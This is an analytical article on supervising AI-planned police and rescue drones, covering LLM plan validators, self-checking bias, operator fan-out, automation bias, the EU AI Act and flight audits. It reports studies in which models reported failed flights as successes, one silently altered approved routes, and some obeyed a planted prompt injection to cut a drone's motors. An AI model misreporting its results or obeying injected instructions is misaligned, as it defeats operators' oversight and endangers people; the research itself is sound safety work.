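The real rate must have been lower for some missions. Of the 70 tower-inspection programs that reached the trajectory check, only six passed, so the validator wrongly accepted at most 9%, even if all six were bad. Still, Astu and colleagues rightly conclude that the validator can't be the only safeguard.

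Of the six runs that never produced an accepted plan, two were farm surveys and four were tower inspections. AeroEval's procedure refers such runs to a person, but the paper doesn't report what happened next. An expert might have fixed each plan quickly or found the request impossible. The one human decision in AeroEval's sequence is therefore untested. It is also oddly placed, because the person receives the plans that the software rejected, while a wrongly accepted plan moves towards flight marked as passed.

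The researchers flew three accepted programs on a real drone, a small DJI Tello, in an open field with a radius of about 50 metres. The missions were a virtual delivery, a farm survey and a search for a person in a high-visibility vest. Each was flown once and succeeded. An expert had reviewed every program beforehand, and the researchers had shortened the distances to suit the drone's battery. The flights show that a plan can work outside the simulator, but not how safe it would be to skip the expert's review.

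The starting point in these experiments was low partly because AeroEval's main tests used an old model, o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. When Astu and Simmhan gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the full set of information about the drone and its surroundings, AeroGen succeeded on the first attempt in 25 of 25 analytical runs. With only the fixed rules and command list, the success rate was 8%. Newer models write much better plans, although 25 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%.

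Errors may also become harder to catch as the models that write plans improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as checkers of one another's answers and found that they caught a smaller share of errors when a stronger model had written the answers. Weak models' answers often contain contradictions, which are easy to spot. A strong model will probably send an approver fewer bad plans, but the remaining ones may look more convincing.

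A complete AeroEval run, including simulation, took from about two minutes for a search-and-track mission to 2.4 hours for a tower inspection. AeroEval would therefore suit a planned search or a standard flight pattern that a department tests in advance, but it is too slow to check a new plan for each emergency call.

### Who checks the validator?

By default, o3-mini both writes and judges AeroEval's programs. It gets different instructions for each job, but Astu and colleagues warn that its errors may still be correlated, so it may fail to catch its own mistakes.

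A second check can lose most of its benefit if its errors are correlated with those of the first. If two checks each miss 20% of 1,000 bad plans, the first lets through 200. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of those 200, so 40 bad plans, or 4% of the original 1,000, pass both checks. But if both checks miss exactly the same plans, all 200 get through.

Most real cases fall between independent errors and identical ones. If each check misses a share *q* of bad plans and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of bad plans that passes both is *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). With *q* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, 12% of bad plans pass both checks, three times the 4% that would pass if the checks were independent.

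In the farm survey, many programs started from the wrong edge of the field. If the model misread the request or the map when it wrote the program, it could easily make the same mistake when judging the flight.

Of the studies that measure how language models judge their own work, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest to plan checking. Its judges answered yes-or-no questions that ordinary code could also settle, such as whether a program passed a particular test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if they had written it themselves. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts on those tests were correct, so it can't have passed many failed answers, its own or others'. Two of the 12 judges showed no such bias on the programming tests. A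 majority vote among several models reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Newer models show a similar tendency on less clear-cut questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered doctors' clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

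In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this apparent favouritism arises because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To test this, they compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions. In reruns of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

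This is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates of self-preference, but it does little to reassure someone approving a flight. A validator that can't work out whether a route crosses a building is dangerous even if it doesn't favor its own work. Replacing it with another model may not help if the same problem is hard for that model too.

On balance, it is still better to have a plan checked by a different model from the one that wrote it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models improved results least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different family of models. The more alike the writer's and checker's answers were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. AeroEval's researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 15 flights the experts judged, and it agreed with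 o3-mini on 87% of them. They left a full test of cross-model checking for later.

Asking the same model to start over is less promising. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small models questions about medical images. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the problem again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. The researchers also tried a loop of judging and correcting much like AeroEval's. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval.

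Those percentages probably don't carry over to drones, because AeroEval's simulator gives the judge new evidence that the medical models didn't have. But the remedy that helped in the medical study seems relevant. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would differ if its answer were wrong, then look only for that detail. For a drone route, the equivalent could be the shortest distance between the flight path and each building, which ordinary code can calculate exactly. AeroEval currently leaves this to a language model, which has to infer the geometry from a list of coordinates and a written description. Replacing that step with a calculation would take little effort and remove one source of shared error.

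Fixed limits have done well in tests. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly simulated drones through a server with a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In 110 trials, the models were asked to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the fence. The models did not send the command in 48 trials, and the server blocked it in the other 62. But the models' own accounts were unreliable. Across all the experiments, the models reported 62 of the 124 failed flights as successes.

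A geofence can enforce only what someone has written into it. It can keep a drone out of a neighbourhood, but it cannot check whether the drone has searched the right park.

### What is left for the human approver?

AeroEval compares a program with the request, so it doesn't evaluate the request itself. In one of its test missions, the drone searches for a person in a high-visibility vest and follows them. The person could be an injured worker. If police changed the description to a protester in a red jacket, the program could match the request just as well and pass AeroEval's check.

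Software can enforce some written limits on a flight's purpose. For example, Nashville's rule that the camera stay off until the drone reaches the scene would be easy to check in a flight program. But someone still has to decide whether the stated reason for the flight is true, whether it justifies the surveillance, and whether the policy allows it.

The approver also has to consider whether the simulation matches the real site. AeroEval's program, simulation and trajectory check all depend on descriptions of the same area. If a construction crane went up yesterday and nobody added it to those descriptions, every stage may miss it. A second model wouldn't help, because it would use the same outdated description. A pilot who can see the site, or a dispatcher who knows about a street fair, has information the software lacks.

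To use that knowledge, the approver needs a summary that shows the route on a current map, the date of the obstacle data, the description of the target and the condition that makes the drone start following someone. A notice saying only that the plan passed would invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for tests of how well plans transfer from simulation to reality and how much work they leave for human approvers. AeroEval's three field flights are a small start on testing transfer, but its researchers didn't measure approvers' workload.

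### Where do other systems ask for consent?

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) shows the operator a map before the drones leave. The operator describes the mission in one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. A model marks places to inspect on an older aerial image, and fixed software divides them among up to five drones. A smaller model then examines the drones' camera frames for signs of the incident.

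In 255 simulated missions, the drones located the incident 244 times, or 95.7%. The researchers counted a mission as successful if at least one reported frame showed the incident. A typical mission reported 37 frames, and in the median wildfire mission only 57% of them showed the fire. The incidents were synthetic, the simulation had no wind or obstacles, and the researchers had tuned the detector on the same maps used in the test.

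A person reviewing the route before launch could have caught at most five of the 11 failures. In those five, the model placed no waypoint near the incident, and an operator might have noticed an unmarked house on the map and added it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the detector missed it, which reviewing the route could not have prevented. Sautenkov and colleagues didn't test human operators, so nobody knows how many of the five a person would have caught.

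Showing someone a map of the planned route puts a human in the loop only if the drones wait for approval and then fly that route. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, one model silently rescaled the coordinates before dispatch, which shifted every route. If an operator had already approved the waypoints, the drones would have received a different route. The researchers fixed this by moving the route calculations from the model to ordinary code.

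NELV, a Purdue University system described in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives the language model even less to do and the pilot more chances to intervene. The model only interprets the request. If a pilot asks to check all forests within 5 km of the university, the model returns a starting point, a target, a range and a number of drones. Conventional algorithms then plan the route. The pilot can inspect and change the result after each stage, and a safety pilot monitors the flight.

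This is probably the easiest arrangement to supervise, because a pilot can check four short entries much faster than a program. The pilot still has to check them carefully, because NELV keeps the previous number of drones or assumes one if the pilot doesn't specify a number. *PEACE* (2026) takes a similar approach for more complex missions. Its model fills in a fixed-format plan instead of writing free-form code, and a separate safety service checks every movement command before the drone carries it out.

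Before a dangerous action such as cutting the motors, DroneServer, the system that Ramos Silva and Burke built, sends the language model an "are you sure?" message with a one-time code. No person sees the message. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the mission text, some models followed it, returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the model can't read or write to, such as a button that the operator presses, but they have not built such a channel.

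## What can a person supervise while the drone flies itself?

A confirmation button that only the operator can press will stop a bad command if the operator has time to look at it and is willing to refuse. Both are less likely when the drone flies itself and the operator has several to watch. In Omaha, one police pilot may operate up to four drones. The pilot may be busy with one when another starts following the wrong person. Or the pilot may look at the video, see the software's box around a figure and believe it. Giving the pilot fewer drones won't necessarily fix this second problem, which is one of judgement rather than attention.

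### How many drones can one person handle?

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

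fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and the pilot then needs 30 seconds to redirect it, the pilot can attend to four other drones while the first one searches. The fan-out, or the number of drones one pilot can manage, is therefore 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five.

This assumes that the pilot turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait, because the pilot is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

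fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds, the result is 120 ÷ 50 + 1, or 3.4, so the pilot can handle three drones instead of five.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula in a simulation where one person supervised four military aircraft. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because people failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The cut was 36% even in a highly automated version, where aircraft should have had little to wait for. They present the new formula as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many aircraft a person can control.

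Workload is another reason to stay below the limit. With five drones, the pilot in the example is busy for all of every 150-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% ceiling would allow 3.5 drones, so again three, before accounting for any waiting.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that neglect time is also easy to overestimate. They first measured it by giving a simulated robot a goal and timing how long it made progress alone. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw the robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it with a long task and gave it a short one. Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots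 grows, so a pilot who needs 30 seconds per drone with two in the air may need 40 with five. A 2025 dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also finds the older models too optimistic, partly because neglect time mixes what a robot can do with how people behave.

The "plus one" in the formula is the drone the pilot is handling. Olsen and Wood's version counts that drone only to the extent that it keeps doing useful work during that time. If it hovers while the pilot thinks, four of the five drones are working at any moment.

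For police work, the hardest part is defining acceptable performance. A drone that only has to stay in the air and avoid buildings might need no attention for most of its flight, but one that has to follow the right person can fail whenever two people cross paths. If the pilot can leave 20 seconds between checks of the target and each check takes 10 seconds, the fan-out is three, even with no waiting. Omaha's limit of four could be comfortable for drones on their way to calls but too high for drones following people.

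### What pilots lose track of

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a fan-out estimate with what pilots knew about their drones. From early trials, the researchers estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings for seven minutes. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

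| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

(The fleet totals multiply the average per drone by the number of drones.)

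With ten drones, just inside the estimated limit, the pilots covered almost twice as much as with five, but they had already lost track of many of the drones in trouble. A manager who looked only at coverage would probably give them 15. But one licensed pilot said "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

The study had only six pilots, and the researchers made GPS failures more frequent in larger fleets, so pilots with more drones also had more problems to handle. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and treat five to ten as the practical range. That range applies to a carefully planned inspection of stationary buildings. The researchers did not test search and rescue or tracking a moving target.

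The number of drones can also change suddenly when several emergency calls come in together. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy. They did worse after increases of eight or twelve drones, and better after decreases of that size. After small reductions, participants tended to report a higher workload than when the number hadn't changed. A pilot who has just handed over one of several drones may therefore still feel the effort of watching them all.

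Spotting a missing coloured dot is much simpler than police work, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often do it. Their study is better evidence about sudden changes than about how many drones a department should allow.

Even a single drone can be hard to follow. In Wang, Xing and colleagues' *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored one simulated vehicle while up to three others converged on it. These hazards could come from eight positions around a ground vehicle, or from 14 positions at three heights around a drone. With screens alone, participants rated their awareness at 21.3 on average for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. They also found the drone more work to monitor. A vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction raised the drone score to 21.5, with no significant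 change in workload.

Part of the gap between ground and air must come from the more complicated aerial scene. The scores also measure only how aware people felt, as Wang and colleagues did not analyse whether participants had located the hazards correctly. In the drone task, participants gave the same average rating with the vest alone as with the vest and screens together. A vest could therefore help a pilot notice approaching aircraft, a job rooftop observers used to do, but the pilot can't use it to determine whether the person on the screen is the one police are looking for.

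### One person and a hundred robots

A limit of three, five or ten drones seems hard to reconcile with field trials in which one person supervised a hundred robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran with a mixed swarm of ground and aerial vehicles at Army urban training sites. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme that set out to show that one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

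The two sets of results are compatible because a swarm commander doesn't attend to each robot in turn. The second team deployed its vehicles based on mission-wide objectives, so one instruction could cover many of them. If a commander directs five groups of 20 vehicles, the fan-out formula applies to the five groups.

Grouping works well when the robots are interchangeable. If one of 20 drones searching a park breaks down, another can cover its area. But when police use 20 drones to follow 20 people, someone has to check that each drone is following the right person, and grouping the drones doesn't reduce the number of checks. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* suggests delivery drones as a civilian use. Delivery seems a better fit for grouping because the sender has already chosen the address before takeoff.

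A few minutes of overload also matter more in police work. A flight to an emergency call may last only ten minutes, so the pilot could be overloaded for most of the time a drone is following someone.

### Believing the software

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on something the machine got wrong. In the gunshot mission, the software might mark a bystander and the pilot might send officers after them. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't point it out, for example when the software marks nobody and the pilot overlooks a wounded person under a tree.

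In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

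*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports an experiment closer to police drone work. In it, 78 online workers and seven people with drone expertise watched recordings of simulated search missions, each about 90 seconds long. The interface explained what each drone was doing and why. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started tracking it. The workers who watched this mission answered 23% of the questions about its status correctly, compared with 62.5% for those who watched a drone correctly recognise mist. Five of the seven experts also believed that the object was a person.

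Of the workers who saw the mistaken drone, 81% said they had checked the video or wanted to. Some found the objects in it hard to make out, which may be why the software's answer was so persuasive.

The comparison between 23% and 62.5% is weaker than it looks because different workers watched the two missions, and recognising mist may be easier than judging a small object from above. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse, but they had no recordings without explanations for comparison. The experts' mistake is more worrying, although seven people are too few to give a reliable error rate.

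Stronger evidence has since come from radiology, where people also judge an image with a machine's suggestion beside it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it wasn't. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. Radiologists study still images and have years of training, so it would be surprising if pilots watching live video were much harder to mislead. The FleetScape study and the other 2026 experiments above measured awareness and workload, so they don't show how often a pilot rejects a false detection.

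Pilots also bring expectations of their own, and US military investigators named confirmation bias as one cause of the 2021 Kabul strike.

The limits on attention and judgement make each other worse. With 15 drones, the FleetScape pilots mostly stopped managing individual drones and waited for alerts. This is sensible, and probably the only way to supervise a large fleet. But a pilot who looks only when alerted cannot catch what the software missed, such as the six incidents that UAV-SwarmAgent's drones flew over without reporting.

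### When should the drone ask?

Supervising a drone can take less attention if it needs a person's consent only for the most important decisions. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) describes CAIRN, a search-and-rescue system that works this way. CAIRN assigns a probability to each of five search strategies, based on the terrain, the weather and how lost people of the missing person's age usually behave. When a drone finds a possible clue, a language model assesses it and CAIRN updates the probabilities.

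The drones' freedom depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues measure as entropy. They give two examples:

| Search strategy | One strategy dominates | No strategy dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Area around the last known position | 65% | 23% |
| Waterways | 12% | 22% |
| Trails | 10% | 22% |
| Shelters | 8% | 21% |
| Contour lines | 5% | 12% |

The entropy is about 1.6 bits in the first case and 2.3 in the second, which is close to the maximum for five strategies. In the first case, the drones may continue the area search or switch to it by themselves, but any other switch needs a person's approval. In the second, they may move among the top four strategies as long as they notify the operator, but they need permission to search along contour lines.

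So the drones get more freedom when CAIRN's estimate of the best strategy is less certain. If four strategies are about equally promising, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and having to approve every switch would wear the operator out. But a drone that abandons a strategy that is far ahead is going against most of the evidence.

Suppose a drone then finds a red hat floating in a lake that matches the missing child's. CAIRN multiplies the probability of a waterways search by 1.8 and rescales all five search probabilities to total 100%. In the first case above, waterways would rise from 12% to about 20%, while the area search would fall from 65% to 59%. The area search would still lead, so a person would have to approve sending drones to the lake. In the researchers' simulated mission, the operator approved a switch like this and a drone found the child on the shore.

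That mission demonstrates the procedure but doesn't test how well a person supervises it. The team set many of the probabilities by hand and ran no study of operators, so nobody knows how often operators would refuse a bad switch. A request that arrives with a picture, a reason and a ready-made plan may be very easy to approve. CAIRN is also slow. Each language-model step took 30 to 45 seconds, so a clue that went through all five reasoning steps would take two and a half to four minutes. That delay is acceptable in a search for a lost hiker, but a person running from gunfire would be far away by then.

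Whether a drone asks for approval should also depend on the stakes. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the level of confidence that matters depends on the consequences of the decision. Suppose a police department considers it three times as bad to follow an innocent person as to lose a suspect. Its drone should then follow someone without approval only if the software estimates a more than 75% chance that the person is the suspect. In a search for a lost toddler, a 1% chance that the drone has spotted the child might justify a closer look, because ruling out a false alarm takes only a minute and a missed child could die. An engineer can calculate the threshold, but police leaders or elected officials should decide how bad each mistake is.

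All of this relies on the software detecting when it might be wrong. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, warn that a model can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. They work for a company that builds systems with independent checks, so they have an interest in the point, but it is correct. In one recording from Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, for example, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. The researchers had assigned the report high confidence, so a drone that requests help only when its confidence is low would not have asked for any. For the same reason, the interface left out the detailed explanation it showed for doubtful cases. Only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake.

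### Explanations and second reviewers

More detailed explanations don't always help. In the same experiment, some workers watched two drones react to different events at once. Of those given brief explanations, 64% understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. The detailed explanations described changes in flight mode, speed and height, which took time to read and didn't help anyone decide whether the drone was right.

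An explanation is more useful if the pilot can check it. "Person detected, 92% confidence" gives the pilot no evidence to check, because the 92% is the software's own estimate. Showing the video frames behind the detection would be better, especially with one feature to look for, such as whether the figure has moved. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put frames in the detailed explanation, but some workers then looked at those instead of the live video. If the software shows the frames that triggered a mistaken detection, the pilot may see only the frames that make it look correct.

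A second human reviewer, like a second software check, helps less if they make the same mistakes as the first. If two people each accept a false detection five times in seven, as the experts did, they will both accept the same one about half the time, even if their errors are independent. The share will probably be higher if they look at the same frame, with a box already drawn around the blurred shape. The obvious remedy is to show the second person the video before revealing what the software or the first reviewer concluded. This takes longer, so it is practical before an arrest warrant but much less so during a chase.

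### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

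Awareness is a weak defence, though. Three of the seven experts in the 2021 experiment did research on computer vision and must have known that detectors make mistakes. Only two experts rejected the false person, so at least one of these researchers accepted it. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, but it requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could reasonably interpret this to mean that a pilot shouldn't oversee more drones than they can follow.

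The rule for biometric matches is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a police drone's software matched a face in a crowd to a wanted person, one officer's agreement would not be enough.

This rule has two weaknesses. First, EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the areas where a wrong match is most likely to get someone detained. Second, the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator. They also suggest that a log entry from each person may be enough, so two colleagues could comply by clicking "confirm" in turn on the same screen.

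As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them for uses such as police biometrics until 2 December 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, police forces may have another year before Article 14 affects their drones.

Many drones will fall outside it anyway. Article 5 does not cover software that follows a person without identifying them, and such software is not clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. The pilot in the gunshot mission could therefore supervise a drone that tracks people through a city without the protection of Article 5 or the rules for high-risk uses.

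### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice or override good advice. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they otherwise couldn't justify. For example, a police department could answer every worry about false detections by saying that a pilot always checks, even if it had never tested whether pilots catch the errors.

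In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control over what happened, takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew with a confusing situation that automation had given them little practice in handling.

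A more recent case fits her description well. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had reportedly been watching a television programme on a phone, so there was some basis for blame. But Uber had put one person in a car that drove itself nearly all the time and relied on them to stay alert.

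A police department could easily do the same. If it gives a pilot four drones and one follows the wrong person, the flight log will show the pilot's name, but probably not that the pilot had been dealing with another drone for the previous 40 seconds.

Green's critics can point out that people do catch some failures. In one of the 2021 recordings, a drone lost the ability to return home by itself, and a blinking icon on the interface indicated that it needed manual control. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. This was an easy test because the failure was obvious and the signal was clear. But if a department removed its pilots because they miss subtle errors, it would also lose their help with failures like this one.

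Another reply is that the quality of oversight depends on conditions that an organisation can provide. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it and the right intentions. A pilot with a recall button has the power but may lack the information, depending on the quality of the picture, the number of drones and whether anyone has explained how the detector fails. If organisations can provide these conditions, the sensible response to Green is to demand better oversight instead of giving up on it.

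Green doesn't want to remove people either. He proposes requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review that case and reject it. This is a lot to ask of a small police department, which can't run its own experiments on pilots, but a state agency or the manufacturer could run them by inserting known false detections into recorded missions and counting how many the pilots accept. On balance, Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. The available experiments give departments good reason to keep a pilot, but very little reason to tell a city council that the pilot will catch the software's mistakes.

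Testing pilots does not solve Elish's problem, because even a well-tested pilot will sometimes be the nearest person to blame. The proposed US Part 108 rule would help a little by making the organisation, rather than the flight coordinator watching the flight, responsible for it. Treating a particular pilot fairly also depends on the record of that flight, which should include how many drones the pilot was watching, what was on the screen, what the software had flagged and how long the pilot had to respond.

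## How is a mission evaluated after the drone lands?

In New Orleans, anyone who flies a police drone must complete a flight log by the end of their shift. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2024) lists the log's contents: the reason for the flight, its time, place and duration, the GPS or telemetry data, the drone's serial number, and the names of the pilot, any observers and the supervisor who approved it. The log also covers what happened, whether the flight served its purpose, and any safety or equipment concerns. The list doesn't include what the software flagged or how many drones the pilot was watching.

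A reviewer may have the video, the telemetry (the drone's automatic record of its position, height, speed and battery), the dispatch record of what the caller reported and, if the system keeps them, the software's alerts. The reviewer uses these records to judge separately whether the flight followed policy, whether the pilot flew safely and whether the software's detections were right.

When a drone is sent to a gunshot alert, one overall verdict on the flight isn't enough, because the drone can fly to a permitted call, spend ten minutes following a bystander and still land safely. To check the policy, a reviewer compares the alert and the dispatch record with the purposes the department allows, then looks at where the camera pointed. To check safety, the reviewer looks at the drone's height, its distance from buildings and how much battery it had left when it landed. To check the detection,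 the reviewer needs to know whether the person the software picked out had anything to do with the gunfire. The drone's records often can't settle that, though officers on the ground may have found out.

Ordinary code could help check every flight for policy and safety problems, for example by listing flights with no matching emergency call or flights above the height limit. Checking detections takes far more work because someone has to watch the video, including the parts where the software detected nothing.

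### Who reviews police flights, and how many?

In New Orleans, the Professional Standards and Accountability Bureau must review all flight documentation every quarter and publish a summary of how many flights there were, what they were for, and whether they followed the policy and served their purpose. This is thorough, but the bureau isn't required to watch the video, and the documentation starts with a log that the flight crew wrote. If a pilot wrongly describes a flight as a search for a suspect, the bureau may not find out unless someone opens the recording.

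The Bangor Police Department in Maine also reviews every mission. Under its *BPD Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the drone team writes an after-action report, which the police chief and the lead drone pilot go through. Other departments' policies are less specific. Newport Beach Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System* (2025) calls for random quarterly audits of drone recordings, without specifying how many. San Luis Obispo Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* has a supervisor audit flight documents "at regular intervals" and record the results.

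The NYPD documents every mission on a deployment form, which takes its flight data from an automated log. But its 2026 policy doesn't require anyone to review a set share of missions afterwards. Commanders and investigators can request an audit of computer activity, and the department investigates allegations of misuse. Both usually depend on someone already suspecting a problem.

Reviewers are often involved in the drone operations they review. In a small team like Bangor's, the lead pilot may well have flown the mission or trained the person who did. In Baxter, Minnesota, the same coordinator trains the pilots and audits their flights. The San Francisco Police Department's draft order *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026) gives one manager authority over all drone operations and also requires that manager to ensure that "any audits are conducted and reported".

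Pilots are useful in reviewing the safety of a flight, because an experienced pilot will notice a badly judged landing that a desk officer would miss, and crews learn from discussing their own flights. But it takes no flying skill to see that a camera was pointed at somebody's garden for four minutes, and a pilot's colleague is a poor choice to decide whether the pilot had a reason.

The timing of a review can matter as much as who does it. San Francisco's draft lets drone pilots close a call from the air without an officer visiting the scene. If the pilot and the software both miss an injured person, the response ends there. The department would probably then treat the video as having no value as evidence, and under the draft it can't keep such footage for more than 30 days. By the end of a quarter, about two-thirds of such footage from that quarter would have been deleted before a reviewer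 could see it.

Deleting footage quickly protects people who happen to live under a flight path, so keeping all of it longer is not clearly better. A department could instead review a random sample every week, before the deletion deadline.

### How well do people search drone images?

Mountain rescuers depend on review after the flight, because a missing person may appear as a small patch of colour in one photograph. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Croatian mountain rescue service reviews its images. Its drones take a picture every four seconds, producing more than 2,000 in a day's search. Rescuers at the base, at home and in the field examine them for 5 to 45 seconds each, which takes between 3 and 25 hours in total for each day of flying.

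*Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) cites an average recall of 68% for searchers reviewing such images, meaning they found 68 of every 100 people pictured. Their precision was 59%, so 41 of every 100 things they marked weren't people. They took about 33 seconds per image and got worse as they tired.

Gotovac and colleagues ran simulated searches in which the "missing" people carried GPS locators, so the researchers knew where everyone was. Their software found a larger share of the people than the experts did. The experts were more accurate when they looked at images the software had already marked. This is a good reason to show reviewers the software's marks, as long as somebody also looks at the places it didn't mark.

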